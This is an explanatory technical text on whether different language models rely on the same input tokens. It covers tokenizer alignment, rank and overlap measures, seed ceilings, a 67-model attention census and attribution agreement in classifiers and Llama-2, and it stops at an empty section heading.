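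The output is hard to hold constant because models write different responses. If one model calls a mixed film review "positive" and another calls it "negative", and each mask explains its own model's answer, the masks may differ only because the answers do. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing models on the same prompt and target token. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses responses that no model wrote. It computes a separate set of scores for every answer option in 1,200 multiple-choice questions, including options a model would reject.

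The drawback of a shared response is that one of the models might almost never produce it. That model's mask then describes how it handles a text to which it assigns a low probability. Researchers can instead keep only the prompts on which both models give the same answer, as Liu and colleagues did with their proxies, but this leaves out the prompts on which the models are most likely to differ.

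Explaining a long response also requires choosing which token to explain. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies wrong answers, so it explains the token where the answer goes wrong, such as "Lyon" in a reply about the capital of France. Four language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two proposals were within a few tokens of each other. The models agreed this closely far more often than chance would predict. The comparison with chance is needed because random picks also often land close together. In a ten-token response, two random picks are within three tokens of each other 58% of the time.

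The ranking of prompt tokens can also depend on whether the score is a probability or a log-probability. When Nguyen used both, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47, even though both scores always put candidate next words in the same order. Nguyen used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path. At any single point, the gradients of the two scores differ only by a factor that is the same for every token, but this factor changes along the path because the probability does.

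The choice of eligible positions has a similar effect. When Nguyen excluded the model's own generated words, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed (an overlap of 0.56).

Template tokens cause a further problem because model families use different chat templates. A formatting marker in one model may have no counterpart in another, so a comparison usually has to leave these tokens out and rescale the remaining shares. Dropping the template and the generated words from Nguyen's figures, for example, would raise the question's share from 25% to about 71% without any change in the model.

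A model's internal choices can also be held fixed. Nguyen's main test model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the software can either recompute this selection at every step or freeze it. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the total it should equal by a median of 47% when the selection was recomputed and 17% when it was frozen. Anyone comparing such a model with an ordinary one should state which option they used.

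Finally, the masks of both models have to come from the same attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier study of six methods in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to unstated choices, such as the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. If two teams score two models with different methods, low agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

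### How to match different tokenizers

*Byte Language Models* (2026) compares the tokenizers of Llama, two generations of Qwen and a model of its own, and finds that they place most token boundaries at the same points in its test text. The remaining differences still matter, because if one tokenizer splits a word that another keeps whole, every later token shifts position.

The masks can be compared character by character, since the text has the same characters for both models. But token scores must first be converted to character or word scores, and there are several ways to do this. One model might tokenize "wonderful" as a single token with a score of 0.9, while another splits it into "wonder" and "ful" with scores of 0.6 and 0.3.

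- Wang and colleagues divide each token's score evenly among its characters and then add up the characters of each word. Both models give "wonderful" 0.9.
- *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score among a word's pieces. The word scores 0.9 in one model and 0.6 in the other.
- Maiorca and colleagues copy each token's full score to every character it covers. All nine characters get 0.9 in the first model, but in the second, six get 0.6 and three get 0.3.

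Adding up the scores of a word's pieces works well for methods whose scores are meant to add up, such as integrated gradients. It works less well for leave-one-out scores, because removing "wonder" from "wonderful" leaves the fragment "ful", and the effects of removing each piece separately may not sum to the effect of removing the whole word. For leave-one-out scores, it is better to remove the same whole word from both models' prompts.

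Splitting a word into tokens also distorts the probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues, which is low for any token that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt. If a word is split in two, each piece makes the other easier to predict, so both may get low scores even if the whole word is decisive.

Wang and colleagues used their rule on 239 models. They split text into words at spaces, which works for their English questions, but they note that it may not suit code or languages written without spaces. In Chinese, a whole sentence could count as one word.

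Maiorca and colleagues needed a procedure for 67 models and long documents. It has four steps, each of which prevents a different error.

1. Copy each token's score to all of its characters. Without this step, the two lists of scores would have different lengths and no shared positions.
2. Replace the scores with ranks. Otherwise a few extreme values, such as the very high scores that opening tokens often get, could dominate the result.
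3. Divide the document into 50 equal stretches, and subtract from each character's rank the average rank in its stretch. This removes broad trends. If two models both gave steadily lower scores from the beginning of a text to its end, their scores would correlate strongly even if they depended on quite different words.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation separately for each document, and then average over documents. If all the characters went into one calculation, long documents would count for more, and differences between documents would mix with differences within them.

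The tokenizers also reach the 2,048-token limit at different points in a text, so Maiorca and colleagues score only the characters that every model has processed.

The third step can also remove real agreement. If the instruction at the top of a prompt matters most for both models, subtracting the average of that stretch hides this shared emphasis. The comparison then captures only agreement about which words stand out from their neighbours. A typical document in the study had about 4,800 characters, so each stretch covered just under 100 characters, or roughly 16 words.

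Subtracting each stretch's average would also fail on short prompts. "The film was slow but wonderful. Sentiment:" has 43 characters, so each character would be alone in its stretch and subtracting the average would reduce every score to zero. A study of short prompts needs fewer stretches or another check, such as measuring how well position alone predicts the scores.

The first step gives long words more weight, since a nine-letter word enters the calculation nine times. It also makes the sample look larger than it is, because thousands of characters come from far fewer tokens. Maiorca and colleagues therefore base their margins of error on the variation between documents.

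### Spearman, Kendall and Jaccard

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, and n is the number of items, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Unrelated orders give 0 on average. The formula assumes no ties, but copying scores to characters creates many, so the software gives tied characters their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

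Kendall correlation looks at pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings place the same item higher, and discordant if they don't:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a closely related measure, the share of pairs of features that both explanations rank in the same order. Without ties, Kendall correlation is twice that share minus one.

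Jaccard overlap at k ignores the order and compares only the top-k sets, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example below, two models score six words. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Model 1 score | Model 2 score | Model 1 rank | Model 2 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| acting | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| in | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.06 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
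| long | 0.06 | 0.08 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Both models give 70% of their total score to "Superb" and "acting", so their top-2 sets are identical and the Jaccard overlap is 1. The squared rank differences sum to 22, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 132/210 ≈ 0.37. Of the 15 pairs of words, 8 are concordant and 7 discordant, so the Kendall correlation is 1/15 ≈ 0.07. The rank correlations are low because the models rank the four minor words in opposite order, and both measures weight minor words as heavily as important ones.

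The effect is stronger in longer texts. If two models rank the same five tokens of a 100-token prompt highest, in the same order, and rank the other 95 at random, their expected Spearman correlation is only about 0.14. Conversely, the Spearman correlation can be above 0.99 when the top-5 sets have no token in common. This happens if the rankings are identical except that one model's top five tokens are the other's sixth to tenth, and vice versa. An auditor who reads only the top five tokens would see two unrelated masks.

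In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found a real case of similar masks with unrelated rankings. They compared six explanation methods on the same model rather than one method on several models. For one sentence from a film review, the heatmaps looked very similar, and nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall correlation between the methods was 0.01.

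*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) attributes the problem to converting scores to ranks, which turns tiny differences in score into large differences in order. It recommends the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves. In the six-word example, the Pearson correlation is 0.85, which is much closer to how similar the two masks look. However, a single extreme score can determine the result, for instance when both models score the opening token far above everything else.

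However, the choice of measure doesn't explain all the low figures, so some of the disagreement was real, even if the heatmaps for particular sentences looked alike. Neely and colleagues got similar results across their datasets with Kendall, Spearman and Pearson correlations. Two methods that approximate the same Shapley values had an average Kendall correlation of 0.04 on film-review sentences.

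Top-k measures avoid the noise among minor words, but their results can depend heavily on k. The next table continues the six-word example and adds the average overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| k | Jaccard overlap | Average for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Depending on k, the number of top-scoring tokens counted, a researcher could report no agreement, perfect agreement or less agreement than chance from the same scores. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) let the scores determine k by counting a token only if it scores higher than both of its neighbours and the average for the text. On sentence pairs with an average of 21 tokens, this selected about 7 tokens for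 integrated gradients and between 4 and 5 for a Shapley-based method. Agreement improved for some methods, but sets of different sizes cannot reach a Jaccard overlap of 1. For a set of seven tokens and a set of four, the maximum is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Measures with similar names can also have different scales. Two top-5 sets with three tokens in common share 60% of their tokens, but their Jaccard overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Kamp and colleagues calculate the share of methods that selected each token, then average these shares over all tokens selected by at least one method. With two methods, this average cannot fall below 0.5, even if the sets have no tokens in common.

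Comparing masks also requires deciding whether to consider the direction of each token's influence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, and separately counts how many of the top features have the same sign in both explanations. Without the second count, a word that makes "positive" more likely in one model and less likely in another would count as agreement. Gradient norms and attention weights are never negative, so they cannot reveal this conflict.

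### What counts as high agreement?

The lowest reference level for the overlap between two masks is the overlap expected by chance. If two masks each select three words at random from a 20-word text, they share no words about 60% of the time, one word 36% of the time, and two or three words otherwise, which gives an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.09. In a long text, if each mask selects a share p of the tokens, the chance level is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for the top 10% of tokens but 0.33 for the top half. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement for masks of the top 10% but weak evidence for masks of the top half.

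Masks can easily overlap more than random sets do, because scores usually follow some general pattern. For example, if every model favours the beginning of a text, their masks will do so whatever the text says. Comparing masks from different documents tests for this. Maiorca and colleagues found a correlation close to zero in this test, so the models' high agreement on the same document depends on its content. The test cannot show whether that agreement reflects the meaning of the text or something simpler, such as a shared preference for rare words, because rare words also appear in different places in different documents.

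Repeated runs on the same text show how much of the disagreement between two models' masks is noise. Attention and gradient scores barely change between runs, but methods that alter prompts at random can give different scores each time. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tests such a method. The method alters the prompt, measures how much the model's response changes, and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does.

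In one test, researchers ran the attribution method ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts per run. The standard deviation of the scores across runs was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1, so the noise differed more than tenfold between models under the same procedure. The test covers only one prompt and older models, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

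In another test, Dehghani and colleagues added one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared each model's important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If one model's masks overlap by only 0.45 after such a small change, the same overlap between two models is no evidence that they depend on different words.

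Noise also limits how strongly two models' scores can correlate. Suppose repeated runs correlate at 0.8 for one model and 0.5 for another. Even if the two models had identical scores apart from the noise, their measured correlation would be only about √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. A researcher who compared that figure with 1 would underestimate how similar the models are.

The seed ceiling is the level of agreement between copies of one model that differ only in random initialisation or data order. It is a more realistic upper reference than 1. Maiorca and colleagues used ten copies of Pythia, an open model, at each of five sizes, and compared each copy with the average of the other nine.

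| Parameters | Agreement with the other nine copies |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.78 |
| 31 million | 0.87 |
| 70 million | 0.91 |
| 160 million | 0.95 |
| 410 million | 0.94 |

Maiorca and colleagues recommend the two largest sizes as the reference for their main result, an average correlation of 0.87 between a model and the consensus of the others. If the smallest copies were the reference, 0.87 would look better than the agreement between retrained copies of the same model. But the main comparison includes models with up to 117 billion parameters, and the ceiling for models that large could differ.

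Agreement also depends on whether a model is compared with one other model or with a consensus. Among the 410-million-parameter copies, agreement averages 0.90 between two copies and 0.94 between one copy and the average of the rest. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual models, so a consensus is easier to match. A correlation between two models should therefore be judged against a ceiling computed from pairs.

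The masks of two models can be more similar than the seed ceiling, which is the similarity between the masks of two copies of a model trained from scratch with different random seeds. This can happen with a model and a fine-tuned version of it, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights.

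## Do models depend on the same tokens across ordinary text?

On ordinary English text, language models from different developers mostly depend on the same tokens. The main evidence is an October 2026 study by Maiorca and colleagues, who compared 67 open models from 38 families, ranging from 0.27 billion parameters to 117 billion (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). The set includes chat models, code models, models that also accept images, and mixture-of-experts models.

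Maiorca and colleagues drew the 850 documents from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, taking 50 from each of 17 domains, including philosophy papers, old books, medical abstracts and speeches from the European Parliament. The models read these documents without answering questions about them, so a token's score reflects its effect on how the model processes everything that follows. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires a different measurement.

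### How the census scores tokens

Let A(t, s, h) be the weight that attention head h gives to token s when the model processes position t, and let w(s, h) be the length of the vector that the head passes on from that token. The token's marginal attention in that head is

m(s, h) = w(s, h) × (1/n) Σₜ A(t, s, h)

where n is the number of tokens in the document. Adding up the heads gives the per-token marginal attention,

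a(s) = Σₕ m(s, h) / Z

where Z is the sum of m over all tokens and heads, so the scores for a document add up to 1. The list of these scores is the model's token profile for that document.

Here is the calculation for a single head and a text of three tokens, with invented numbers.

| Token | Weight from position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 | Average | Vector length w | Product | Score |
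|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The opening token receives 80% of the attention but only 16% of the total score, because the head passes on a very short vector from it. This correction hardly affects how well models agree, since setting every w to 1 lowers the main result of the census by less than 0.01.

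Marginal influence comes from gradients instead. Let J(t, s) be the table of rates at which each logit at position t changes as each entry of token s's embedding changes. Then

j(s) = Σₜ ‖J(t, s)‖ / Σₛ′ Σₜ ‖J(t, s′)‖

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the effects of token s on its own position and all later ones. The denominator makes the scores add up to 1.

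Marginal attention is related to influence. In a model with one attention layer and fixed attention weights, A × w is the size of the effect that token s has on position t through a single head. Marginal attention adds up these sizes, so it ignores cancellation between heads. It also leaves out effects that reach a position through other tokens. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.64 over 85 documents, compared with 0.02 when the scores came from different documents. Attention is therefore only a moderate approximation of influence, and models that agree closely on one might agree less on the other.

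### How closely the models agree

To compare two profiles, Maiorca and colleagues match them character by character, remove broad trends along the document and compute a Spearman correlation. They compare each model's profile with the consensus profile, which is the average of the other models' profiles, and with each of the other models' profiles individually.

| Comparison | One model with the consensus | Two models |
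|---|---|---|
| 67 models, same document | 0.867 | 0.761 |
| 67 models, different documents | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 10 copies of Pythia-410M, same document | 0.942 | 0.900 |

The margins of error for the first row are 0.003 for the consensus and 0.005 for pairs. They reflect the choice of documents but not the choice of models.

The last row is the seed ceiling. The copies come from *PolyPythias* (2025), for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five small Pythia models nine times each, with new initial weights and the data grouped into different batches. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had spikes in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. These runs may have lowered the ceiling a little, since the 160-million-parameter copies agree slightly better.

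Attending to the same tokens does not guarantee the same answers, so an auditor should not infer from matching profiles that two models will behave alike. When van der Wal and colleagues gave the copies multiple-choice science questions, the answers agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is loose because the questions and the census documents are different texts.

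### Why a consensus gives higher figures than a pair

The figures 0.867 and 0.761 describe the same amount of agreement. Suppose each model's profile combines a part common to all models with an independent part of its own. If the common part accounts for a share r of the variation, any two models correlate at r. Averaging k models cancels out much of their individual parts, so the correlation between one model and the average of k others is higher:

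R = r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

This follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to estimate the reliability of averaged human ratings. With r = 0.761, the formula closely predicts what Maiorca and colleagues measured as they added models to the consensus.

| Models in the consensus | Measured agreement | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
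| 10 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| 20 | 0.863 | 0.866 |
| 66 | 0.867 | 0.870 |

The predicted value cannot exceed √0.761, or about 0.872, however many models the consensus includes. The formula also works for the Pythia-410M copies, where a pairwise agreement of 0.900 predicts an agreement of 0.943 between one copy and the average of nine others. The measured value is 0.942. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) cautions that the formula strictly applies only to intraclass correlation, so it is an approximation for Spearman correlations, though evidently a good one here.

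On this reading, about three quarters of the variation in a typical model's ranks is shared with the other models. For someone replacing one model with another, the pairwise figure of 0.76 is the relevant one, because the new model has its own deviations from the consensus.

### Related and unrelated models

Agreement is highest between a model and a version trained from it, and lowest between models from different labs. The table gives correlations between two models, and the range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of pairs.

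| Relationship | Pairs | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 | 0.924–0.993 |
| Image-reading model and the text model inside it | 3 | 0.941 | 0.928–0.951 |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.889 | 0.807–0.945 |
| Pythia copies of equal size, different seed | 225 | 0.821 | 0.628–0.933 |
| Same architecture, different lab | 28 | 0.788 | 0.693–0.896 |
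| Different lab and data | 85 | 0.755 | 0.547–0.868 |

Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to requests, but it hardly changes which tokens of an ordinary document receive attention.

The seed row pools five model sizes, down to models with only 14 million parameters, whose copies agree much less than those of larger models. The row therefore doesn't show that unrelated models agree almost as well as two copies of the same model, or that a change of seed matters more than a change of size. The pairs of 410-million-parameter copies alone reach 0.900, slightly above the figure for different sizes within a family. Maiorca and colleagues also warn that the level is not directly comparable with the other rows, because they scored the seed pairs on longer stretches of text, with a median of 5,676 characters instead of about 4,785.

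Sharing an architecture makes little difference to how well two models correlate. The average is 0.788 for pairs that share an architecture and 0.755 for unrelated pairs, a gap smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.06 and 0.09, respectively). The census includes many close relatives, such as several versions of Qwen2.5, but they can't have raised the overall average much, because it is only 0.761 across all 2,211 pairs. A few unrelated pairs correlate below 0.55, so a developer can't assume that any two models will match well.

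Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also found strong similarity in an earlier comparison, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, which used a different test. They averaged attention over all heads and layers to get one map per text. Treating the maps as images, they took a map from one model and searched for the most similar map from a second model. Among three models that generate text from left to right, the most similar map came from the same text in 83% to 96% of searches. Among three older models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, the range was 52% to 92%.

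Passing this test is easier than reaching a high correlation, because the right map only has to be more similar than the wrong ones. But the test compares whole maps, including which position attends to which token, while the census keeps only each token's total. Liang and colleagues also altered the models' weights and found that the similarity disappeared, so it comes from what the models learned in training. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention of successive layers, gave poorer results because it concentrated nearly all attention on a few unimportant tokens whatever the text, which made different texts hard to tell apart.

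### Which texts produce agreement

Agreement was high in all 17 domains. Maiorca and colleagues also built a second collection of 8,292 natural documents, almost entirely separate from the first, and tested 12 of the models on it. Agreement on this collection was 0.84 with the consensus and 0.73 between pairs of models, so the result does not depend on one selection of documents.

The agreement does not depend on every model giving commas and full stops unusual scores. When Maiorca and colleagues removed punctuation and spaces before ranking the remaining characters, agreement with the consensus rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.873. Agreement on punctuation alone was 0.865, so the models also agree on which punctuation marks receive more attention than others. Agreement on spaces alone was lower, at 0.73, but spaces made up only about 2% of the characters, and 205 documents had none.

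Agreement was considerably lower on artificial text, at 0.61 with the consensus and 0.41 between pairs. The census includes 150 generated documents of three kinds: one short sentence repeated many times, random strings of the four DNA letters, and rows of random symbols. Agreement on these was still far above zero, although they have almost no linguistic structure.

Scrambling real text separates the effect of the words from the effect of their order. Among Pythia models, which share a tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on the original texts, 0.72 after shuffling the words and 0.60 on random tokens. These figures use attention without the vector lengths and include the artificial documents.

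The models still agree on random tokens, which form no sentences, so meaning and grammar cannot explain that agreement. Perhaps some tokens attract more attention than others in almost any context. The higher agreement on real text suggests that word order and content also contribute. How much they contribute is uncertain, because the 2,048-token limit covers less text when the tokens are random, and Maiorca and colleagues treat the differences below shuffled words as provisional. Properties such as a word's grammatical role and predictability explain only part of the shared profile.

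The same limit applies to the main results, since several of the older models cannot read more than 2,048 tokens at once. Many prompts now contain whole reports or codebases. In the models that Maiorca and colleagues examined, tokens more than 512 positions back accounted for between a fifth and a third of a prediction's dependence, so agreement could differ on much longer documents. The documents tested are also mostly English, and the method needs attention weights, which rules out closed commercial models.

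### Lower agreement with gradients

Gradient scores agree less well across models than attention does. Maiorca and colleagues compared both on the same 100 documents with 16 models from six families. Computing the full marginal influence for every model would have required too much compute, so they used a proxy. At a sample of positions, they computed the gradient of the actual next word's log-probability with respect to each earlier token, then averaged the gradient lengths over positions. Two variants use gradient times input to estimate the effect of substituting the token.

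| Score | With all other models | With other families only | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, without vector lengths | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Substitution | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The models and documents are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the scores. Part of the gap may be noise, because a gradient for a single observed word captures less than the full marginal influence, which covers every logit at each position. If so, the models' true influence profiles are more similar than the measured ones.

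The column for other families is more informative, because most of the 16 models belong to either Pythia or Qwen2.5, and a consensus that includes a model's own family is easier to match. Excluding that family lowers agreement on gradient length from 0.77 to 0.68.

These results matter for masks because many attribution tools use gradients. With gradient times input, a common method, two models' rankings correlate at only 0.48 on average. An auditor could not safely apply such a mask from one model to another, even though the two models' attention profiles would probably match well.

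### Models without attention

Mamba and RWKV models have no attention mechanism. They keep a running summary of the text and update it with each new token. If the shared profile were a by-product of attention, these models' influence scores should not resemble it.

Maiorca and colleagues estimated marginal influence for four Mamba models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two RWKV-4 models. They compared each model's scores with the census's consensus attention profile on 100 documents, 15 of them artificial. The Mamba models' correlations with the profile ranged from 0.42 to 0.47. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which does use attention, reached 0.50 when they scored its influence the same way. All the models, including both RWKV models, correlated with the consensus far better than a profile based on position alone.

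The similar figures suggest that the shared profile comes from predicting the next word rather than from attention itself. Maiorca and colleagues support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, models with similar predictions have similar marginal influence. However, the experiment is small, with only one attention-based model for reference, and that model's own attention is part of the consensus. It also compares influence with attention, so it does not directly show how well a Mamba model's influence matches a transformer's.

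The census removes broad trends along a document, so two models could agree well even if one relied much more on recent text. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a difference of this kind between architectures. It cut the connection from each token to the final one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Mamba-1 models depended strongly on the final token and very little on the early ones, while Mamba-2 models spread their dependence more evenly.

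### Token profiles and head profiles

The marginal attention values also show how much each head contributes. Instead of adding up the heads for each token, Maiorca and colleagues add up the tokens for each head:

p(h) = Σₛ m(s, h) / Z

They average this share over 170 of the documents, which gives one head profile per model. They then divide each model into ten slices, from first layer to last, and compare the slices, because the heads of one model have no natural counterparts in another.

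| Comparison of head profiles | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One model on two halves of the documents | 0.992 |
| A model and a version trained from it | 0.990 |
| Same architecture, different family | 0.820 |
| Same family, different size or version | 0.783 |
| Different architecture | 0.373 |
| Heads in random order | 0.000 |

Head profiles thus depend on the model, and token profiles on the text. Models with the same architecture have similar head profiles even when they come from different families, but their token profiles agree only slightly more than those of models with different architectures.

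The head figures are approximate because the stored data contained only one vector length per layer, so every head in a layer received the same value of w. Two other measures, one of which adds up whole layers, gave the same overall pattern.

Maiorca and colleagues used head profiles to save memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in every head, and software can discard some of them. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, they cut this storage to an eighth and gave each head a fixed share in proportion to its average score on 200 other documents. The model scored 91.9 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 95.4 when it kept everything. A standard method that divides the storage anew for each document scored 72.8.

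The fixed shares scored 91.9 when the researchers measured them while the model repeated each document, but only 53.0, well below the standard method, when they measured them during ordinary reading. Head profiles from ordinary reading are also very stable, with a correlation of about 0.96 between one document and the average of the rest, but they were a poor guide to what the model needed to keep.

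## Do models rely on the same words for one particular answer?

Language models overlap less in the words they rely on for a single answer than in the words that matter across a whole text, where the attention profiles of two models correlate at 0.76 on average. The size of this gap varies widely between studies. In one study, two sizes of Llama-2 shared about one of their three most important words. In another, two Llama models' scores for the sentences behind the same response correlated at 0.94.

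### Text classifiers

Researchers first studied this with text classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared two linear models, XGBoost (a set of decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and BERT. The classifiers judged whether Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews were positive, and whether TripAdvisor-style reviews were genuine. For each text, the paper measured the Jaccard overlap between two classifiers' top words, using up to ten words for full reviews and up to five for single sentences.

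In one Yelp review praising a burrito restaurant, the top ten words by built-in score for a linear model and for BERT had only "quick" in common, an overlap of 0.05. When LIME ranked the words, the two lists shared "and", "fresh" and "favorite", an overlap of 0.18. The built-in scores are coefficients in the linear model and attention weights in BERT, so the first comparison changes the method as well as the model. LIME applies the same method to every model, and it generally raised the overlap between them.

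Two classifiers' top words did not reliably overlap more when they chose the same label. Overlap was generally higher for matching labels on film-review sentences, but not in fake-review detection. Overlap also tended to fall as texts got longer. Part of that fall is due to chance, because two random sets of ten words have an average overlap of 0.34 in a 20-word text and only 0.03 in a 200-word one.

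These classifiers differed in almost every respect. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) changed only the random initialisation. They added layers that choose a label to a pretrained encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into lists of numbers. They then trained two copies with different starting weights in the added layers. Four encoders and four datasets gave 16 comparisons, each using the top 25% of tokens and only texts that both copies labelled the same way.

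As a control, Zafar and colleagues also replaced the added layers of a trained copy with random ones. The table gives the average Jaccard overlaps.

| Scoring method | Two trained copies | Trained copy and control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gradient norm, averaged over noisy inputs | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. Its overlap of 0.65 is far above the 0.14 expected by chance and means that the two copies share about 79% of their top tokens. But the copies have the same pretrained encoder and give the same answers, so a difference of about a fifth of the top tokens is large for a change of seed. Across all the methods, the overlap in individual comparisons ranged from 0.35 to 0.82.

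The control has the same encoder as the trained copy but has not learned how to choose a label. Even so, its gradient norms overlap with the trained copy's as much as a second trained copy's do. This overlap must come largely from the shared encoder, so it is poor evidence that two classifiers base their decisions on the same words. Unlike gradient norms, SHAP does distinguish the control from a trained classifier.

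*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that seeds matter. It compared several sources of randomness in deep learning and found that weight initialisation had the largest effect and made explanations less stable. The Rashomon effect occurs when many models perform equally well in different ways, and here models with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different parts of the input.

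*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) imitated separate training runs by adding small random changes to the attention weights of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Across ten such variants, token rankings by attention had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64. Of the 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% flipped order more than 10% of the time. But these random changes are only a rough substitute for retraining. Retrained copies of Pythia-410M correlate at 0.90 on attention, although on much longer texts.

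### Llama-2 at three sizes

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models from the same family use the same evidence, as a company might expect when it replaces a large model with a cheaper one. The study used Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each of which Meta trained from scratch on the same corpus. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned all three on two tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions have the same meaning.

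The smaller models were 85% to 89% accurate, compared with 91% to 92% for the largest. The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the top three words of each pair of models.

| Models | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |

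Two sets of three words have an overlap of 0.2 if they share one word and 0.5 if they share two. The models therefore typically share about one of their three words with LIME, and between one and two with SHAP. The inputs had about 25 tokens on average, and two random sets of three from 25 would overlap by about 0.08. All the figures are above chance, but the LIME figures are only two to three times the chance level.

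Differences in the models' answers cannot explain the low overlap between their masks. On the inference task, the 70B model was wrong 8.9% of the time and the 7B model 14.5%, so they gave different answers on at most 23.4% of the examples. Even if their LIME masks did not overlap at all on those examples, the overlap on the rest would average only 0.25.

Noise in LIME is harder to rule out. Rai and colleagues ran each test three times and found almost no variance, but an average over thousands of sentence pairs would barely change even if LIME picked different words for each pair every time. Measuring the overlap between two LIME runs on the same model would help separate noise from real differences between models. If that overlap were 0.3, most of the disagreement between models could be noise, but at 0.9 nearly all of it would be real.

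Rai and colleagues' comparison of BERT-base with four smaller variants on the same tasks provides a partial check. LIME gave overlaps of 0.44 to 0.56, so it does not always produce overlaps as low as 0.2. SHAP gave lower figures than LIME in all but one comparison, down to 0.08 for the smallest model on paraphrases, which is about chance level. Which method shows more agreement depends on the model family, so neither is a neutral measure of how similar two models are.

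Rai and colleagues conclude that a smaller model needs its own check before it replaces a larger one. The SHAP results support that advice, even if noise in LIME explains much of the lower figures. If an auditor approved the 70B model because of the words it used, switching to a smaller model would change at least one of the top three words in most cases.

### When each model explains its own response

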